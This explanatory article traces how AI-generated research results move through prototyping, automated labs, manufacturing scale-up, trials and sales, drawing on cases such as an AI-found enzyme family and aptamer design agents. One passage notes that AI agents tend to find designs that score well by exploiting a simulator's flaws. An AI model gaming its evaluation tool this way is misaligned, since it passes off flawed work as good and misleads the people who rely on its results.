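# From AI research result to marketable product: prototyping, manufacturing, trials, approval and sales

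## The steps between a research result and a product

Product development turns a research result into something people or firms can buy. The result may be a finding, a design or a candidate, such as a molecule, material, circuit or method. Someone then has to build a first version, learn to make it in quantity, test it, obtain any permission the law requires and find customers. For medicines and new materials, this usually takes longer and costs more than the research did. AI systems now produce results far faster than laboratories, factories and regulators can deal with them, so these later steps take up a growing share of the time from research to sale.

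A discovery from 2026 shows the contrast between a research result and a product. In September Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that about 950 Claude agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene editing. Its function was still unknown in early October, when Hunt (2026) covered the find for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, says it is essentially the same finding as unpublished work kept in a private Claude account, but does not allege that Anthropic took that work.

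In those 21 hours, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One report described an enzyme gene, a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats, all in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Anthropic's scientists then found in lab experiments that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on those RNAs.

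Before anyone could buy a product based on ART, people would still have to do roughly the following:

1. Show that the enzyme works, and find out what it does for the virus.
2. Show that it also works outside the virus, in a test tube or in human cells, and that a researcher can aim it at a chosen target.
3. Improve it, since an enzyme that suits a virus may be too slow, too inaccurate or too bulky to be a useful tool.
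4. Decide what to sell, and secure the rights to sell it.
5. Make it pure, in quantity, and the same in every batch.
6. If it is to be a medicine, test it in animals, obtain permission to give it to people, run the clinical trials and apply to a regulator for approval.
7. Persuade someone to pay for it.

The fourth item largely decides how long the rest takes. A company could sell ART to laboratories as a research chemical without any human trials. To sell a treatment, it would need every item on the list. The first item might also fail, or turn up a function that nobody has a use for. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London as saying that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives".

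Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) offers some encouraging precedents. Biochemists isolated Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, in 1976, and others built it into PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, in 1988. Researchers in Osaka published the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but nobody showed that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place until 2012. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in November 2023. Much of the delay before 2012 occurred because hardly anyone suspected that the repeats mattered. Researchers already know that ART resembles CRISPR, so its early years could be much shorter. The eleven years from a working tool to an approved medicine are a better guide to how long the later steps might take.

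### Names for the steps

Research is work to find out something nobody knows. Development uses research findings and practical experience to create or improve a product or a way of making one. The boundary is blurry in practice, and item 3 above could count as either. But a research project can succeed by showing that an idea is wrong, while a development project has to produce something that works.

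A prototype is a first working version, built to learn whether a design works. It may be ugly, expensive and handmade. Scale-up is the move from making small amounts of a product to making commercial quantities at a cost and quality that customers will accept. A trial is a test of the product on the people or firms who will use it, in conditions close to those of actual use. For medicines, this means clinical trials. For a part, material or system that one business sells to another, it usually means qualification, in which the customer tests the product before agreeing to buy it. Approval is a regulator's permission to sell, which the law requires only for some products. Launch is the start of ordinary sales.

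Teams rarely go through these steps once and in order. A trial can send them back to the prototype, and a company confident of approval may build its factory while the trial is still running. Digital Watch's *WEF highlights AI shift in life sciences R&D* summarises a World Economic Forum report on medical research. According to the report, research is moving from fixed pipelines towards a continuous cycle of design, testing and revision, and the main constraints are shifting to validation, approval and large-scale deployment. These findings are consistent because software can speed up the design cycle, but each round still ends in a test, and some tests are slow.

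The usual scale for a technology's maturity is the technology readiness level (TRL), which has nine levels. NASA devised it in the 1970s, and the US Defense Department and the European Commission later adopted it. At level 1 scientists have observed a basic principle, at level 2 someone has stated a possible use, and at level 3 an experiment supports the idea. At level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they do so in a realistic setting. At level 6 a prototype works in that realistic setting, and at level 7 it works where customers will use it. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked reliably in normal operation. ART is at level 1, or at level 2 if the hope of a new gene editor counts as a stated use. Medical versions of the scale put the first human trials at about level 6 and regulatory approval at level 8.

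TRLs are useful for checking a press release, because a technology that works in the lab is three levels below one that works where customers use it. They are much less useful for predicting when a product will be ready, because the levels take different amounts of time and money. A drug, for example, may take longer to get from level 6 to level 8 than it took to reach level 6. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone can make the product at a reasonable cost, which is why the Defense Department added a separate scale of manufacturing readiness. Nor does reaching level 9 mean that a technology has a market.

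### What the later steps are for

The steps after research serve four purposes: to learn what existing data don't show, to make the product, to get legal permission and to persuade someone to buy it. A developer can skip a step only if its purpose is met another way.

A company that makes a generic version of an established drug, for example, can skip the large trials because the original maker has already run them. The company shows that the body absorbs the copy as it does the original, and the regulator relies on the original maker's evidence for the rest. Similarly, a start-up can hire a contract manufacturer instead of building a factory, but someone still has to manufacture the product.

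One step often serves several purposes, which makes it harder to remove. A company runs a large clinical trial to learn whether its drug works, but the regulator also uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug, and payers (the insurers and public bodies that decide whether to pay for medicines) use them to decide whether to cover it. If a legislature abolished the approval requirement, companies would still not know whether their drugs worked, and payers would still want evidence. If an AI model could predict a trial's outcome perfectly, the company could learn whether its drug works without running the trial, but it would have to convince the regulator and the payers to trust the model, presumably by checking its predictions against real trials.

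People in research most easily forget that a product needs buyers. Pfizer developed Exubera, an inhaled insulin, set up manufacturing and obtained US approval in January 2006. But few patients and doctors wanted the product, and Pfizer dropped it in October 2007.

Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* sorts the obstacles to progress differently, into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Duraisamy argues that powerful AI mainly eases the first two, with some help on experiments and verification. In Duraisamy's example, AI can help design a better aircraft wing, but the manufacturer must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators, and set up a supply chain and new production lines. Airlines must also retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars.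 Nearly all of these tasks fall under one of the four purposes, and very little of the difficulty comes from a shortage of ideas.

### Four products side by side

How many of these steps a product must go through depends heavily on the kind of product. In the comparison below, the drug figure comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The other ranges are rules of thumb, and some products fall well outside them.

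| | Drug | Battery material | Electronic device | Software product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | A molecule that acts on a disease | A compound that stores more charge or lasts longer | A circuit or sensor that works on the bench | A method, or code that runs |
| Prototype | A small laboratory batch | A coin-sized test cell, then larger cells | A circuit board in a rough case | A working program |
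| Scale-up | A process that makes every batch alike | Tonnes of powder, then cells from a production line | Tooling, parts supply and assembly | More servers |
| Trial | Clinical trials in three phases | Long charging tests, then qualification by cell and vehicle makers | Reliability tests and trial users | Release to a small group of users |
| Permission to sell | Full regulatory approval | Chemical registration; safety tests for finished cells | Radio and electrical-safety rules | Usually none |
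| Buyer to convince | Payers, doctors and patients | A few large manufacturers | Retailers and consumers | Individual users or company purchasers |
| Typical time | 15 to 16 years | 10 to 20 years | 1 to 3 years | Days for a change, months to 2 years for a new product |
| Steps it skips | None | Clinical trials and, mostly, approval | Clinical trials; often new research too | Factory scale-up and, mostly, approval |

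These development times start from different points. ITIF measures a drug's from discovery, while a device's starts with the decision to build it, usually from existing components. Apple took about two and a half years to develop the first iPhone, but research on touch screens went back decades. A device that needs a new kind of component has to wait for that component, so it may take as long to develop as a battery.

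A drug goes through every step because all four purposes apply to it in full. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) explains that before the trials, designing a cancer drug can involve finding a mutation that drives the cancer, working out the structure and function of the affected protein, and finding a compound that disrupts the process strongly enough with few side effects. Researchers then test the compound in cells, in animals and finally in people. Unlike developers of the other three products, drug developers cannot keep adjusting their product as they learn, because a changed molecule is in effect a new drug and much of the evidence for the old one no longer applies.

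A new battery material needs no human trials and no approval on the scale of a medicine's, but it can take as long as a drug to reach the market. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported the lithium cobalt oxide electrode in 1980, and Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, which is quick by the standards of the field. Developers spend the time learning to make the material consistently and finding out how it ages. A car maker that promises ten years of service wants strong evidence that the material will last before it commits. Deregulation would therefore do little to speed up batteries, which is evidence against blaming regulators for most of the delay in bringing inventions to market.

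For software, most steps take days. The prototype and the product are both code, a copy costs almost nothing, and a company can release a new version in the morning, watch how people use it and correct it by the evening. Most software needs no approval, though programs that diagnose patients or fly aircraft do. Sales are often still slow, because a hospital or bank may spend months on security checks and contracts before it installs anything. Jones argues that extremely capable AI could enormously multiply the rate of progress in fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as software design, while the gain may be modest in drug development, where experiments make up a large share. The speed that software developers see every day is therefore a poor guide to the other three columns.

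### Where a drug's money goes

Most of the spending on a new drug also comes after discovery. The standard estimates predate the current AI tools, but they agree fairly well. In a 2010 model of the industry's costs by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, a company spends $873 million for each new drug it launches, including the cost of failures. About 25% goes on discovery, up to the choice of a molecule, 7% on the laboratory and animal tests required before human trials, and 68% on clinical trials and the application to the regulator. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen used data from ten companies and estimated nearly the same division, with $430 million (31%) spent before human testing and $965 million (69%) from then on.

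The share of costs incurred before human testing rises if one counts the cost of waiting. Money that a company spends in the second year of a project earns nothing for a decade or more, so economists add the return it could have made elsewhere. On that basis, DiMasi and colleagues put the total at about $2.6 billion, with 43% of it before human testing. Adding research after approval brings their estimate to almost $2.9 billion, in line with ITIF's statement that the average can exceed $2.8 billion. Faster discovery saves more than one would expect from the smaller share calculated without the cost of waiting, because it also shortens the wait for a return on early spending.

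These figures help in judging claims about a single step. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model sped up aspects of drug design about tenfold. That is a large gain in discovery, but it does not change the trials. Jones similarly argues that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, radically improved one important task but has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

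Only 8% of early-stage candidates reach the market, according to ITIF, so much of the money spent on trials goes to drugs that fail. If AI chose better candidates, it could still reduce spending on trials (the 68%), even though the improvement came at an earlier stage (the 25%). Trials will have to show whether AI-designed drugs fail less often. But better selection mostly reduces the number of failures a company pays for, and does much less to shorten the trials of a drug that succeeds.

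The slowest step matters most because a product cannot reach buyers until that step is finished, even if the others are done early. Shortening it by a year can bring the launch forward by most of a year, whereas speeding up steps that already take only days hardly changes the launch date.

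## Building and testing prototypes

The first prototype of almost anything fails in some way. Its developers then change the design, build a new version and test it to decide what to change next. Each round is called a design-build-test cycle. Some projects need three or four cycles, while others need thousands. James Dyson counted 5,127 prototypes of his first bagless vacuum cleaner. The total time depends on the number of cycles and how long each one takes.

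### What sets the length of a cycle

Suppose a team wants a protein that binds to a particular target, for use in a drug or a test kit. Designing candidates on a computer takes hours or days. The laboratory then has to order the genes, insert them into cells, grow the cells, get them to produce the protein, break them open, purify the protein and measure whether it binds. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for these steps as three to six weeks per round. The cells fail to make some of the designs, so the team never learns whether those would have bound.

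Cutts and colleagues, most of them at Google, avoided most of these steps by working with aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a protein. A machine can synthesise the strand directly, and the strand is the finished molecule. A round takes three bench steps and about ten days, including manufacture and delivery of the DNA, and costs about $3 per candidate. Choosing what to prototype can therefore shorten a cycle more than any improvement in software.

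Much of the remaining time is spent waiting. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that cells take time to grow, that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some disease models give no useful reading until the animals have aged. Researchers also wait for reagents and shared instruments, and have to repeat experiments that fail. A review by Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, describes an AI-run protein engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The project's developers thought better planning could have cut that to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two.

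A company can reduce some of this time. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman says it did this by building its own mouse facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby.

The table gives typical times for one version of a prototype. The aptamer and protein figures come from Cutts and colleagues, and the others are rules of thumb.

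| Prototype | Time to build and test one version | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software feature | Minutes to hours | Running the tests |
| 3D-printed plastic part | Hours to 2 days | Printing |
| Circuit board | 1 to 3 weeks | Making and delivering the board |
| DNA aptamer | About 10 days | Synthesis and delivery |
| Protein | 3 to 6 weeks | Growing cells and purifying the protein |
| Battery cell | Weeks to many months | Charging and discharging it until it ages |
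| Computer chip | 3 to 6 months | Hundreds of steps in the factory |
| Drug candidate in mice | Weeks to more than a year | Breeding, and waiting for the disease to develop |

### Why fewer cycles beat faster thinking

A project that needs ten cycles, each with one day of thinking and 20 days of building and testing, lasts 210 days. If an AI system did all the thinking instantly, the project would still last 200 days. If the system chose its experiments so well that five cycles were enough, the project would last 105 days. Keeping all ten cycles but halving the time for building and testing would shorten it to 110 days.

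AI therefore helps most by making each test more informative. It can even be worth spending longer on analysis. If three days of analysis per cycle instead of one cut the number of cycles from ten to six, the project would take 6 × 23 = 138 days.

Developers can reduce the number of cycles by starting with better designs or by testing more designs at once. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that, for many protein targets, deep-learning tools can now find a binder after a laboratory has tested only tens of designs. Cutts and colleagues tested about 1,000 aptamers in each round and used DNA sequencing to see which ones had stuck to the target.

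A team can also learn more from its failures. In the first round of the aptamer project, none of the 167 new designs for thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, bound to it. Every strand carried the same two end pieces, needed to copy the DNA in the laboratory. The AI agents worked out that these pieces had folded onto the part meant to bind, so they added a stretch of DNA that holds the binding part in shape. In the second round, 26% of new designs bound, and in the third, 42% did. Without the diagnosis, the agents might have spent the second round replacing binding parts that were not at fault.

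Producing more ideas doesn't by itself reduce the number of cycles. Generating a huge number of candidates works in mathematics, where a program can check each one with almost no effort. In biomedicine, as Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that can test 50 molecules a month gains little from a list of 50,000 unless the best ones are near the top.

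### When a simulation can stand in for a test

A good simulation lets a team discard bad designs without building them. It can replace a physical test when the physics is well understood and the team has good measurements for setting it up.

Flow chemistry meets both conditions fairly well. Pumps push small packets of liquid through tubes and a reactor, and the chemist needs to know when each packet will come out. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that built a model of one such rig and calibrated it with sensor readings. The paper then compares the model with 12 runs that were not used for calibration. Each run lasted five to ten minutes, and every packet arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. When the agent added a 45-second pause, liquid flowed past the outlet for 94.48 seconds, against a prediction of 94.60. A chemist could reasonably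 try out a new pump programme on this model before running it on the rig. But the 12 runs used a single solvent with the reactor's lamp off, so they don't show whether the model would be accurate for a reaction that produces gas or clogs the tube.

The physics of antennas is even better understood, and an antenna was an early example of AI-designed hardware that went into service. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center designed it for the agency's Space Technology 5 satellites using an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design, simulates the results and keeps the best. The resulting antenna looks like a bent paper clip. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the engineers had two new designs and prototypes within a month. They still measured the prototypes in a test chamber before the antennas flew in 2006.

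Simulation cannot yet reliably identify which aptamers will bind to a protein. Cutts and colleagues tested whether nine software tools could pick out the binders among 1,441 candidates that they had already tested against myoglobin, a muscle protein. The tools gave 12 different scores. For each score, the researchers calculated the probability that it would rank a random binder above a random non-binder, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was between 0.36 and 0.52 for ten of the scores. It reached 0.73 and 0.76 for the other two, but those scores measure only whether a strand folds neatly and take no account of the protein it is supposed to bind. Little data was available to train the tools, since researchers have solved few aptamer structures and rarely publish their failures.

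Most cases lie somewhere between the pump and the aptamer. Protein design software is much better than aptamer software, yet 60% to over 80% of its top-ranked binders typically fail in the laboratory, according to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026). Such a tool is still well worth using. If it raises the share of good designs from one in a thousand to one in five, it saves a great deal of laboratory work, but someone still has to test the five to find the good one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recommend using simulations as filters like this in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They add that AI agents are particularly good at finding designs that score well by exploiting a simulator's flaws, so designs from an agent that searches harder may need more physical checks.

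### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which the University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together, makes new inorganic materials from powders. A laboratory of this kind repeats four steps:

1. The software chooses an experiment. It uses a model, fitted to earlier results, that predicts how well each possible recipe will do and how uncertain that prediction is.
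2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, then bake them in a furnace.
3. Instruments measure the product. X-ray diffraction, for example, gives a pattern that shows which crystals the powder contains.
4. The software adds the result to its data, refits the model and returns to step 1.

The first step, choosing what to test, saves the most cycles. Suppose the model predicts that recipe A will score 70, give or take 2, and recipe B 60, give or take 15. Recipe A has the higher predicted score, but testing it would add almost no information. A common rule is to add the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives A 72 and B 75, so the laboratory tries B. As results come in and the uncertainties shrink, the rule increasingly picks the recipes that really are best. In newer laboratories a language model may choose the experiments, sometimes using such a statistical model as one of its tools.

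The robots at the A-Lab still need human help, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Even with these stoppages, Sisson reports, the laboratory completes its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

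Other measured speed-ups vary widely. In the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues, one robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, against 120 hours by hand, making it 1.7 times as fast. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. The researchers estimated that a person would need half a day per experiment, or 344 days, which would make the system about 40 times as fast.

The second system handled 16 samples at a time. If its batches were full and ran one after another, it completed 43 of them in 192 hours, or about four and a half hours per batch, which is roughly half a chemist's working day. Almost the whole gain came from running 16 experiments side by side and working through the night, rather than from doing each experiment faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues say the same of robotic laboratories in general, and warn against comparing them only with one person doing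 one experiment at a time.

Throughput (how many experiments finish per week) therefore rose far more than latency (how long one takes) fell. If a development team can list its 688 experiments in advance, it gets the full 40-fold gain. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the other 15 places in the batch are of little use. Most projects are in between, because the software can use the results of each batch to plan the next, but cannot use one experiment's result to plan the others in the same batch.

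A robotic laboratory can sometimes shorten the experiment itself. One automated materials platform in the review cut the time for sintering, the baking that fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Biological experiments can't be shortened as much. Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of a project with 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for cells or animals. If future automation made the other nine months of work 25 times as fast, the laboratory work would still take about 3.4 months.

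### A laboratory that sets itself up

Most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for unless specialists reprogram them. In a project based at the University of Toronto, Bai and colleagues gave much of this reprogramming to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Researchers supply a goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its equipment. The agent then builds a digital twin, a computer model that it keeps matched to the real room, and plans the robot's movements in the model. It refines the delicate movements on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors. Once a procedure works reliably, the agent saves it as an ordinary program, because stopping to reason at every step was too slow for the chemistry.

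In the main test, the system made quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres across that glow under ultraviolet light. It filled a plate of 96 small wells with 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients. A pipetting robot carried out 236 commands, and a robot arm then took 19 steps to move the plate, seal it and load it into an instrument. The instrument kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured the glow. The brightest wells were at pH 10, the least acidic setting tested, and the glow in the top well was still increasing at the end. The obvious next step is to try a higher pH and a longer wait.

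People still set the goal, approved the plan, mixed the starting solutions by hand in a fume hood and pipetted them into the plate that the robot drew from. An operator could stop the robots at any time. Elsewhere in the project, people had to step in when agents got stuck disagreeing with one another, and help set the depth of a needle, which the cameras couldn't judge. Automation didn't shorten the eight-hour reaction. Any time saved was in setting up the laboratory, and Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering work this saves.

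The same system also designed and made a machine part. A device for stirring and lighting samples had nothing to hold the vials in place, so the agent designed a three-hole holder to fit an empty slot and printed it in plastic. One robot arm pressed it into position, and the agent ran the stirrer for 60 seconds with a vial in the holder. The liquid swirled as it should. This was a complete design-build-test cycle with hardly any human labour, but an easy one. The holder bears almost no load, and a minute is too short to test for wear. An engine part would have to survive heat and vibration for thousands of hours, so testing it would take far longer than designing it.

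### Google's false hit

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented two related projects on AI agents in wet labs, which handle liquids and biological samples. One is VERID, software that Delley and colleagues built to connect agents to laboratory robots. It keeps a running record of where everything is and how much liquid each container holds, and it simulates each block of commands on a copy of that record before the robot moves. In one simulation, it rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips. Delley and colleagues tested VERID only with food colouring and water, which is a sensible way to find mechanical faults but doesn't test the difficulties of working with biological samples.

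In the other project, the aptamer study, the agents were misled. After the first round against myoglobin, strands that fold into a compact shape called a G-quadruplex looked promising, so the agents kept them as the majority of the second round. That round seemed to go well at first, as the share of all candidates that became at least twice as common after contact with the protein rose from 6.5% to 12.4%.

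But the laboratory had also run controls, exposing the same strands to magnetic beads with no protein on them and to other proteins. Many of the G-quadruplexes stuck to those as well. Of 89 apparent binders in one comparison, 72 were not specific to myoglobin. Once the researchers had corrected for the beads, the hit rate among new designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%. An agent on the project found the cause in the data without human help. The agents moved most of the third round to other shapes, and the hit rate rose to 33.5%.

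The agents' recovery is impressive, but a hit needs much more work before it becomes a useful molecule. Cutts and colleagues made eight of the thrombin candidates individually and measured how tightly each one bound. The four that bound strongly were built around DNA sequences that other researchers had already published. Of the four entirely new designs, two bound weakly and two barely at all. According to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

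### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab had run into a similar problem three years earlier, with no control to catch it. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Chemists questioned whether the products were the materials the paper named, and whether those materials were new.

A group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. Many real materials are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The A-Lab's targets came from computer predictions that gave each element its own fixed positions, and the two arrangements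 can produce very similar X-ray patterns. The group also found that the software interpreting the patterns made mistakes that a trained person would have noticed.

*Nature* later published a correction, and Sisson's 2026 account treats the episode as a test case for the limits of autonomous science. The A-Lab is still running. The weak point was the third step of the loop, in which the software compared each pattern with the material it had been trying to make and counted a reasonably good match as a success. The dispute doesn't show that robots are bad at making materials. A developer who uses such a laboratory should have a specialist check a sample of its successes by a second method early on, because every later experiment builds on the software's earlier identifications.

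### Signs that a prototype programme is going wrong

The first thing to check about a promising result is its controls, which should include a sample expected to fail and one expected to succeed. In the aptamer study, the random DNA strands failed in every round, as expected. The four published myoglobin binders should have worked but also failed, which suggested that the test conditions differed from those in which other researchers had found them. Without controls, software can learn the wrong patterns from test results. When Cutts and colleagues trained a program on early results uncorrected for sticky beads, it learned to favour the sticky shape, and its predictions on later batches were worse than chance.

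Results that don't repeat are another bad sign. In automated laboratories, the usual causes include failures that trigger no alarm, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples (*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, 2026). A team should remake its best prototype from fresh materials, on another day and preferably with another instrument, before relying on the result.

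A result can also repeat perfectly and still be wrong, because repeats don't reveal an error that affects every run in the same way. In one of the VERID tests, a robot was supposed to halve the strength of a dye at each step, but it diluted it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person who watched the video saw that the pipette was working at the very bottom of the well, where dense dye collected and the floor partly blocked the tips. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth of the liquid almost fixed the problem.

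In another test, the eighth of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent had stirred the stock with the other seven, so it repeated the test but left the first channel out of the stirring instead, and the shortfall moved to the first channel. The seven stirring tips had been carrying extra dye on their inner walls, and the eighth had delivered the correct amount. When a team suspects a faulty part, swapping it with another is often more informative than running the same test again.

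The last warning sign is a simulation that nobody has compared with a physical test. In the third aptamer round, the agents included 25 designs that a leading structure-prediction program had rated with high confidence, and none of them bound. Any team can run a similar check by including in each batch a few designs that its simulation ranks low. If the low-ranked designs do as well as the top-ranked ones, the simulation is not helping the team choose designs.

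## Making the product in quantity with parts and processes that exist

A prototype that passes its tests shows that someone can make one working unit. To sell the product, a company must make thousands or millions of units, all close enough to the one that passed, at a cost that leaves a profit. Some designs need major changes before a factory can do this, and a few never reach that point.

### Why a working prototype may be impossible to manufacture

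Parts are often the first obstacle. An engineer who needs five sensors can use up the last stock of a discontinued model or ask a supplier for samples of one that isn't yet in production, but neither source can fill an order for 50,000.

Tolerances, the permitted errors in each dimension, cause trouble in production because parts have to be interchangeable, whereas a technician building a prototype can file each part until it fits. Suppose ten parts sit end to end, each accurate to within 0.1 mm. If every part has the maximum error in the same direction, the stack is 1 mm out. Independent errors partly cancel, so most stacks are accurate to within about 0.3 mm (0.1 × √10). If the product works only when the stack is within 0.1 mm, many units will fail even though every part meets its specification. The company must then buy more accurate parts or change the design, for instance by adding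 an adjusting screw.

Some ingredients are too expensive or too scarce to make a product in quantity. The cancer drug paclitaxel originally came from the bark of the Pacific yew. A century-old tree held roughly enough for one dose, and stripping the bark killed the tree. Chemists later learned to make the drug from a compound in the needles of a more common yew, and the needles grow back.

A process can also fail in bigger equipment, often because of heat. Suppose a chemist runs a heat-releasing reaction in a one-litre flask, then moves it to a 1,000-litre vessel of the same shape. The vessel is ten times as large in each direction, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the volume but only 10 × 10 = 100 times the surface. Each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface it had in the flask. If the flask was already near its cooling limit, the larger batch heats up, which speeds up the reaction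 and releases heat even faster. This may cause unwanted by-products or, at worst, an explosion.

Engineers can add one ingredient slowly, so that the heat comes out over ten hours instead of one, but some products break down in that time. They can also put cooling coils inside the vessel, or pump the mixture through many narrow tubes side by side. Each tube is as easy to cool as the flask, but this setup needs more pumps and has more places where a blockage can form.

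Design for manufacture means choosing parts, shapes and materials that suit factory production from the start. A team that leaves this until the prototype is finished may have to change the design and repeat many of its tests. Developers can also build AI tools that take manufacturing into account. Fortune's *CuspAI raises $100 million in new venture capital funding* (2025) describes a start-up whose "synthesis-aware" models favour materials that chemical companies can make.

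### How small failure rates add up

Yield is the share of units that meet the specification. If a process has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the yield is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield is about 90%, so the same factory makes nearly two and a half times as many good units. Someone building a single prototype hardly notices a 1% failure rate, because they can repeat the failed step. Chip factories use hundreds of steps, so they need far better than 99.9% at most of them.

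The yield largely determines the cost of each good unit. If it costs $10 to take a unit through all 100 steps, each good unit costs about $27 at a yield of 37% and $11 at 90%. Finding faults early also lowers the cost. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a factory that removed every bad unit straight after the step that spoiled it would spend about $17 per good unit instead of $27, excluding inspection. The yield would still be 37%, but the factory would stop spending money on ruined units.

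### Using parts on sale now, or waiting for new ones

A company can design its product around parts it can buy today, or wait for a part or machine that would make the product better. The table gives rough waiting times when there is no shortage.

| Item | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Standard part in a distributor's stock | Days |
| Standard chip made to order | 2 to 6 months |
| Steel mould for plastic parts | 1 to 4 months |
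| Custom chip, from first design to volume production | 18 months to 3 years |
| Large power transformer for a factory | 2 to 4 years |
| New chip factory | 3 to 5 years |

Suppose a company can build a portable device with an off-the-shelf chip, which would give eight hours of battery life and allow a launch in six months, or with a custom chip, which would give 12 hours but take two and a half years. The company will usually do better to sell the eight-hour version first and use the proceeds to develop the custom chip. It should wait only if hardly anyone would buy the first version.

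AI can make the catalogue route much faster. In late 2025 Quilter, a start-up in Los Angeles, used its software to lay out a small Linux computer. Layout starts from a schematic, a diagram of the parts and their connections, and sets where each part and copper track goes on the board. Nijhawan (2026) reports in All About Circuits that one engineer took two boards with 843 components from schematic to factory-ready layout in less than a week. The computer started up on the first attempt. Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the same job, according to PCD&F's *Quilter AI tool lays out complete computer design in less than week*. TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs* puts the human work on Quilter's version at 38.5 hours, about an eleventh as much. These figures come from Quilter.

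TechRadar also reports that the team designed and assembled the machine in a week. Nijhawan's account that the week covered only the layout is more plausible, because a factory still had to make the boards. VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* explains that the software worked from a reference platform that the chip maker NXP publishes for one of its processors, rather than inventing the computer. Starting from a proven circuit probably helped the boards work first time. PCD&F notes that projects often allow for three to five respins, or corrected versions of a board. Avoiding those could save as much time as the fast layout, but one success doesn't show how often the software's boards will work first time.

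The layout is also of little use if the company can't buy the parts. Quilter's computer has 2 GB of DRAM, or working memory, and 32 GB of flash storage. Both kinds of memory have become scarce because AI data centres are buying so much. *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were signing long-term contracts in July 2026 to secure supplies. In the third quarter, global DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to Counterpoint research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Average revenue per unit shipped therefore rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier, perhaps partly because makers were selling more of their expensive types.

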